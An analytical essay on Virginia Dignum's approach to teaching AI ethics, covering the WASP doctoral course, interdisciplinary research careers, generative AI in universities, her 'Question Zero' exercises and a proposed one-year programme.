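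Application means choosing a solution and building it. The student writes code that stores each letter's score, the version of the software that produced it, and the name of anyone who overruled it. The teacher can mark this too, by giving the system and the patient's complaint to a second student and asking him to find out why the patient's letter scored low. If he can't, the record is inadequate, even if the first student writes well about accountability.

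The WASP syllabus covers appreciation and analysis well, and the simulated design problem partly covers application. The students' comments suggest that this isn't enough. In 2023 they found technical discussion lacking, and in 2024 they asked for methods of building ethical systems. Two weeks may be too short for all three levels. In 2023 the teachers responded by planning a lecture on explainable AI (ways of showing why a system produced a result) and optional lab exercises for WASP students.

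The European project proposed hackathons, in which small groups build a solution to a problem in one to three days. In *Conducting Ethical AI Hackathons*, Mora-Cantallops and Ceccarelli (2022) suggest that teachers could use them for assessment. The studies they cite come from fields such as software engineering and healthcare, and several rely on what participants said they had learned. A hackathon would give students practice in applying what they learn, but a hurried prototype is poor evidence of careful judgement unless the teacher also marks the reasons behind it.

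### Who should teach it

Better assignments also need teachers who can mark them. Five of the 11 interviewees wanted investment in expertise, through training or new appointments, and six warned against introducing the subject before universities had enough people to teach it. Three said degree rules left too little room for broader interdisciplinary topics. A lecturer who wanted law students and engineers to design the hospital's record together might find that neither degree gave credit for the work.

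Aler Tubella and colleagues have doubts about training computer science lecturers in ethics and law, though it would be the quickest solution. They cite *"You can't sit with us"*, a 2021 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and two co-authors, on the "exclusionary default" of teaching AI ethics purely through computer science. If computer scientists choose the problems, methods and teachers, they can unintentionally leave out other disciplines. In the hospital, they might treat the complaint as a record-keeping problem and never ask a lawyer what the patient is entitled to know.

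The WASP course avoided this by having WASP-HS staff teach the legal part, and students rated that part lowest in 2023. One year's ratings don't justify giving the law lectures to engineers. But visiting specialists need time to learn what technical students already know, and a two-week course gives them very little.

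## Research careers, generative AI and public understanding, 2023 to 2026

In *On the importance of AI research beyond disciplines* (2023), Dignum and 19 other researchers, nearly all of them in Sweden, criticise the way academic careers depend on contributions to existing disciplines through publications, funding and teaching. If they are right, the transdisciplinary students Dignum called for in 2021 would be at a disadvantage in academic careers. Someone with a doctorate in both law and computer science, for example, usually has to find a job in a department of one or the other.

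### The price of mixed training

Seven of the paper's authors revised it in 2024. In this version, Dignum and colleagues say that people who work across fields can have a lower h-index because they publish in many different journals and conferences. Universities often use the h-index to compare researchers. A researcher has an h-index of ten if ten of her papers have at least ten citations each.

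Suppose two researchers have each written ten papers. One publishes only in computer science, where each paper gets ten citations, so her h-index is ten. The other divides his papers between law and computing. Few lawyers read computing conference papers and few computer scientists read law journals, so half of the people who might cite each paper never see it, and each gets five citations. His h-index is therefore five, even though the index counts citations from every field and his papers may be just as good.

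The authors add that such work often shows results only after five to ten years, once a new research community has formed around it. By then, someone with a new PhD will have applied for several jobs. The argument is plausible, but the authors give no figures on hiring or promotion and say their call reflects their own experience. WASP-HS could supply some evidence by tracking its first graduates and comparing their jobs with those of people with single-discipline doctorates.

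### Asking why only one discipline was used

The 2023 paper proposes seven guidelines. It asks universities and funders to treat research beyond disciplines as at least as important as disciplinary research, to stop pressing people to say which discipline they belong to, to value exploration, and to treat tensions between disciplines as a source of ideas. It also proposes that peer reviewers of AI research routinely ask authors to "justify why only one discipline was applied". In 2024 Dignum and her co-authors also asked for more time, since collaborators have to learn each other's concepts and methods before they can produce much that is new.

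The 2024 version gives the example of engineers who use AI to manage a city's traffic lights and improve the flow of cars, while nobody considers how to have fewer cars on the road at rush hour. A reviewer who asked why the engineers had worked alone might discover that they had never spoken to a transport planner.

The question is a poor fit for other papers. Someone who proves that a learning algorithm will settle on an answer needs only mathematics, and would soon learn to paste in a standard sentence saying so. Journals could keep most of the benefit by asking the question only of authors who make claims about people or recommend a use for their system.

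Dignum and her co-authors also came to demand more of interdisciplinary work, and now want "agonistic" research, in which disciplines challenge each other's basic assumptions. They contrast this with research on "ethical, legal and social issues", an approach that grew out of the Human Genome Project. In that approach, scientists and engineers do the technical work, and lawyers, ethicists and social scientists comment on it afterwards.

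This criticism also applies to teaching that Dignum has helped provide. WASP's compulsory two-week course covers "ethical, legal and societal aspects" of AI, but doctoral students take it alongside technical projects that so short a course is unlikely to change. A joint project in which a lawyer could make a computer scientist change the research question would better address the criticism, but both students would then face the career problem described above.

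### Judging work without a shared method

A hiring committee might reply that it favours single disciplines because it knows how to judge them. Dignum and colleagues concede much of this, calling research beyond disciplines "notoriously difficult to evaluate". If each project creates its own methodology, reviewers have no established standard to apply.

Dignum and colleagues want reviewers to consider whether the work engages the people it affects, shapes public discussion and contributes to change. In 2024 they went further and ranked a study's public reception above its citations. These measures would help a researcher whose work had changed a hospital's practice without attracting many citations. But they measure influence, and an influential study can be wrong. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and his co-authors published a paper in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and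 autism. The link was false, but the paper shaped public discussion for years and changed many parents' decisions about vaccination. Dignum and colleagues ask for *positive* impact, which would exclude Wakefield's paper, but a reviewer in 1998 could have known this only by checking its methods.

Influence also takes time, so the measures are of little use for a new PhD. A more practical approach would be to have a specialist from each discipline check the part they understand, and then ask the researchers what they would have done differently without the other discipline. If they would have changed nothing, the project probably did not need both disciplines. A doctoral committee could do this at a thesis defence.

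### Education after ChatGPT

Generative AI raised a more immediate problem for universities because students can now hand over much of their writing to software. In June 2024 Dignum discussed her 2021 article with the philosopher Paul Formosa in *AI Special Series Pt 3* (2024), an 18-minute episode of In the CAVE, a podcast from Macquarie University in Australia. The discussion started with the example of a student with writer's block, who can get anything from better phrasing to a complete draft from a chatbot, and how this affects critical thinking and original expression.

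Princeton University Press published Dignum's *The AI Paradox*, a book for general readers, in February 2026. According to the publisher's description, its central idea is that the more AI can do, the more it shows the value of human creativity, empathy and moral reasoning. The library record lists eight chapters on subjects such as justice, regulation, power and superintelligence, and none of their titles mentions education.

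The central idea is attractive but hard to test, because AI's failure at a task can be taken as evidence that people are irreplaceable, and its success can be taken to highlight whatever people still do better. A teacher needs to know which abilities those are and whether people will still be better at them when today's students graduate.

Dignum spoke about universities more directly when the book came out. In Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026), she says they should again become "spaces for critical thinking" and cultivate judgement, responsibility and intellectual courage. She fears they will fail in their democratic function if they become "mere transmission belts for skills and innovation pipelines". Her focus has widened since 2019, from mainly what engineers should know to what purpose universities should serve for everyone who attends them.

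Judgement still depends on knowledge. If a lecturer gives law students a chatbot's draft on a tenant's right to appeal and asks them to find the mistakes, a student who knows the rules may notice that the deadline is wrong, while one who has learned only to be critical will suspect the whole text and be unable to say what is wrong with it. Universities that want graduates with judgement will have to keep teaching a good deal of ordinary knowledge and skill.

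In Carnegie Council's *The Myth of AI Inevitability*, podcast host Kevin Maloney asked Dignum in July 2026 about the pressure on students and professors to become more efficient with AI, and the temptation to let it think for them. She answered that people should first ask why they are using it at all, and why they want to do more in less time. These questions are useful for essays, which teachers set so that students practise working out an argument. A chatbot that saves students the time also takes away the practice. Students lose much less by using one to format a bibliography.

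In the same interview, Dignum objects that people now treat generative AI as the whole field. Other kinds of AI work from rules, plans or causal relations, and she considers them more transparent and easier to regulate. This is a reason for universities to keep teaching these methods, even if most new students want to learn about chatbots.

### Question Zero

Dignum's teaching now regularly includes what she calls "Question Zero", whether to use AI at all. In her first job, in 1986, she was developing a system to help plan subsidised housing in Lisbon, and it once proposed giving a family a home where other people already lived. She told the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation that this taught her the importance of reliable data. The incident also illustrates why Question Zero matters, since one could conclude that the housing office needed an up-to-date register before adopting AI.

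Much of this teaching takes place through the AI Policy Lab, which she directs. Umeå University launched the lab in January 2024, partly funded by the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, and planned workshops, seminars and training programmes for policymakers, researchers and the public. One event was for people who run public services, including healthcare, transport and schools, and who often decide whether to buy a system. Dignum gave the keynote, and the topics in Umeå University's *AI in public service* included the skills these organisations need.

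In August 2025 the lab invited public bodies, companies and academics to spend an afternoon trying out and helping to improve a self-assessment tool based on Question Zero. Umeå University's *Responsible AI Self-assessment Workshop* (2025) describes the tool as a way to help organisations reflect before they act. The best test of the tool would be whether any organisation answers no. The lab could contact each one six months later and ask whether it had dropped or changed a system it was planning to use.

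Dignum's April 2025 exercise for school educators describes a school that is considering software to predict which students will struggle, based on their past results, attendance and behaviour. Teachers have to decide whether AI is suitable for this. They can answer yes because it is accurate, yes if it explains its decisions, yes if it is fair and does not use private details, or no because teachers should always make such decisions.

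Three of the four answers are yes, and the only no is based on principle. A school could have more ordinary reasons to refuse. Its teachers may already know who is struggling, or it may have no money for extra lessons, in which case a list of names won't help anyone.

The answer that combines fairness with privacy also contains a conflict that is easy to miss. Suppose students who speak another language at home tend to get low marks in their first year and then catch up. Software without data on home language will treat the low marks as a lasting problem and flag too many of these students. To correct the error, the school would have to give the software the detail it wanted to keep private. Dignum does ask the teachers whether the system should use family background or home language, so a good discussion could uncover this conflict. Having someone in the room who knew how such software makes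 its predictions would help.

### What she teaches technical students

Dignum continued to teach WASP's compulsory course after 2023, although her name does not appear in its evaluations from that period. For the 2025 winter school she prepared a 90-minute session on writing for politicians and officials. In Dignum's *Writing Policy Briefs Workshop*, students state a problem in two or three sentences, present two solutions with one advantage and one difficulty each, and recommend one. Khairova lists the session among the strengths that students mentioned.

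Writing briefs is good practice for engineers who will have to explain technical choices to others, but short, persuasive writing can leave out what the reader most needs. Dignum's model brief is about attacks that trick AI systems with small changes to their input. According to the brief, these attacks reduce accuracy "by up to 80% in some models". An official would also need to know which models these are and how likely anyone is to attack them.

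In 2026 Dignum organised the winter school with two Umeå colleagues. *Winter School on Ethical, Legal, and Societal (ELS) aspects of AI* (Bhuyan, Khairova and Dignum, 2025) lists it as open to WASP and WASP-HS students and to paying outsiders. After the previous year's school, Khairova had suggested moving the course between universities and adding more group exercises, but it stayed in Umeå. Umeå University's *Timetable* for 11–13 March includes about twelve hours of teaching. A game and a Question Zero exercise together take two hours and 45 minutes, as does law. Explainable AI, fairness and data privacy get three and a half hours, which should suit students like those who asked for more technical content in earlier years.

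Dignum shared the opening hour with Monowar Bhuyan. In her slides, *AI: Responsibility in a Changing World*, she again calls responsible AI multidisciplinary and lists much the same subjects as in 2019. She tells students to question, justify and document their design choices. A teacher can mark this work more easily than a general sense of responsibility.

She also divides the problems of AI governance into two groups. AI safety means preventing harm from AI itself. It includes technical reliability, control of more capable systems, alignment with human intentions, and existential risk. AI ethics and responsible AI are about the effects on society, such as discrimination, unclear accountability, misinformation, job losses, and the concentration of power.

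The division helps newcomers see why two people who both say they work on the risks of AI may have little in common, but it is less useful for sorting actual problems. Dignum puts misuse in both groups. A self-driving car that fails to recognise people in wheelchairs is a safety problem because it is technically unreliable, and it also discriminates against them. Her slide lists alignment under safety, but alignment also involves choosing values, and the philosopher Kalle Grill followed her with a lecture called "Alignment with what values?"

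Another slide for students says that solutions "need to be social rather than technical". But the car needs both kinds of solution, because its developers have to train it on more pictures of people in wheelchairs, and somebody has to make sure that they test for this before they sell it. The slogan overstates Dignum's position, since her own account of responsible development includes data quality and auditing algorithms.

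### Claims about what AI cannot do

Dignum also tells the students that AI is not intelligent. She says language models rely on correlation rather than causal mechanisms, cannot think morally, and are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". The same slide appears in her September 2025 version of the lecture, and its wording closely follows a 2023 newspaper essay about ChatGPT by Noam Chomsky and two co-authors.

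The claim about possibility is too sweeping. In July 2025, two months before that version of the lecture, Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. For one problem, a full answer had to show how many lines of a certain kind an arrangement could contain and prove that no other numbers were possible. Dignum's warning that fluent language does not prove intelligence is still sound, but the examiners marked the proofs for correctness rather than style.

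Her remark about correlation describes how developers train these models better than it describes what the models can do. Her claim about morality is harder to check, because people disagree about what counts as moral thinking. A model may also discuss a dilemma well and still act badly, which is a more specific reason to keep people in charge than the claim that machines cannot think morally.

Dignum's case for responsibility does not depend on these claims, because a bank is accountable for refusing a mortgage however capable its software is. She seems to recognise how quickly such limits change. In the Carnegie Council interview, she offers "what AI cannot do yet" as a working definition of AI and mentions chess, spam filters and digital maps as former frontiers. Technical students are likely to notice when a slide is out of date, and some may then take the rest of the lecture less seriously.

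### A blueprint for a one-year programme

Some of Dignum's co-authors have proposed a longer education in *Educating artificial intelligence for humanity and society* (Tucker, Lindgren and colleagues, 2026). It would be an advanced programme of 60 credits, which a university could extend to a two-year master's degree. Dignum is not one of the twelve authors, six of whom also co-wrote the 2023 paper.

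The proposal comes from a workshop that WASP-ED held at Uppsala University in 2024 for 13 researchers from nine institutions. The discussions produced five themes, including human rights, the foundations of AI and how AI is changing professions. Tucker and colleagues used these to design four modules. The first introduces the basics of AI and its place in society, the second is called "AI in the Wild", the third is about crossing boundaries to build better systems, and the fourth is a thesis.

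Students would learn by doing, work on real problems and involve the people affected. A one-year master's degree in Sweden requires a thesis of at least 15 credits, which leaves up to 45 for the other three modules. That is fifteen times as many as WASP's compulsory course has, and probably enough for a law graduate to learn some programming and statistics as well as discuss them.

A workshop of 13 people can produce a reasonable list of subjects and reveal where teachers from different fields disagree, but it cannot show how many students would apply, what they would learn or whether employers would hire them. The participants came mainly from the social sciences and humanities, so the proposal is weak evidence of what engineers think such students need to know. This matters most for the module on building better AI. Tucker and colleagues checked the blueprint against WASP-ED's own AI curriculum,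 which can reveal missing subjects but not whether the teaching would work, because both documents are plans.

A university could find out more by first running one module for law students and engineers together. It could give each group a faulty system to examine at the beginning and a different one at the end, to see whether the law students had become better at finding technical faults and the engineers at finding legal ones. It would also learn whether the two groups could agree on what to fix.
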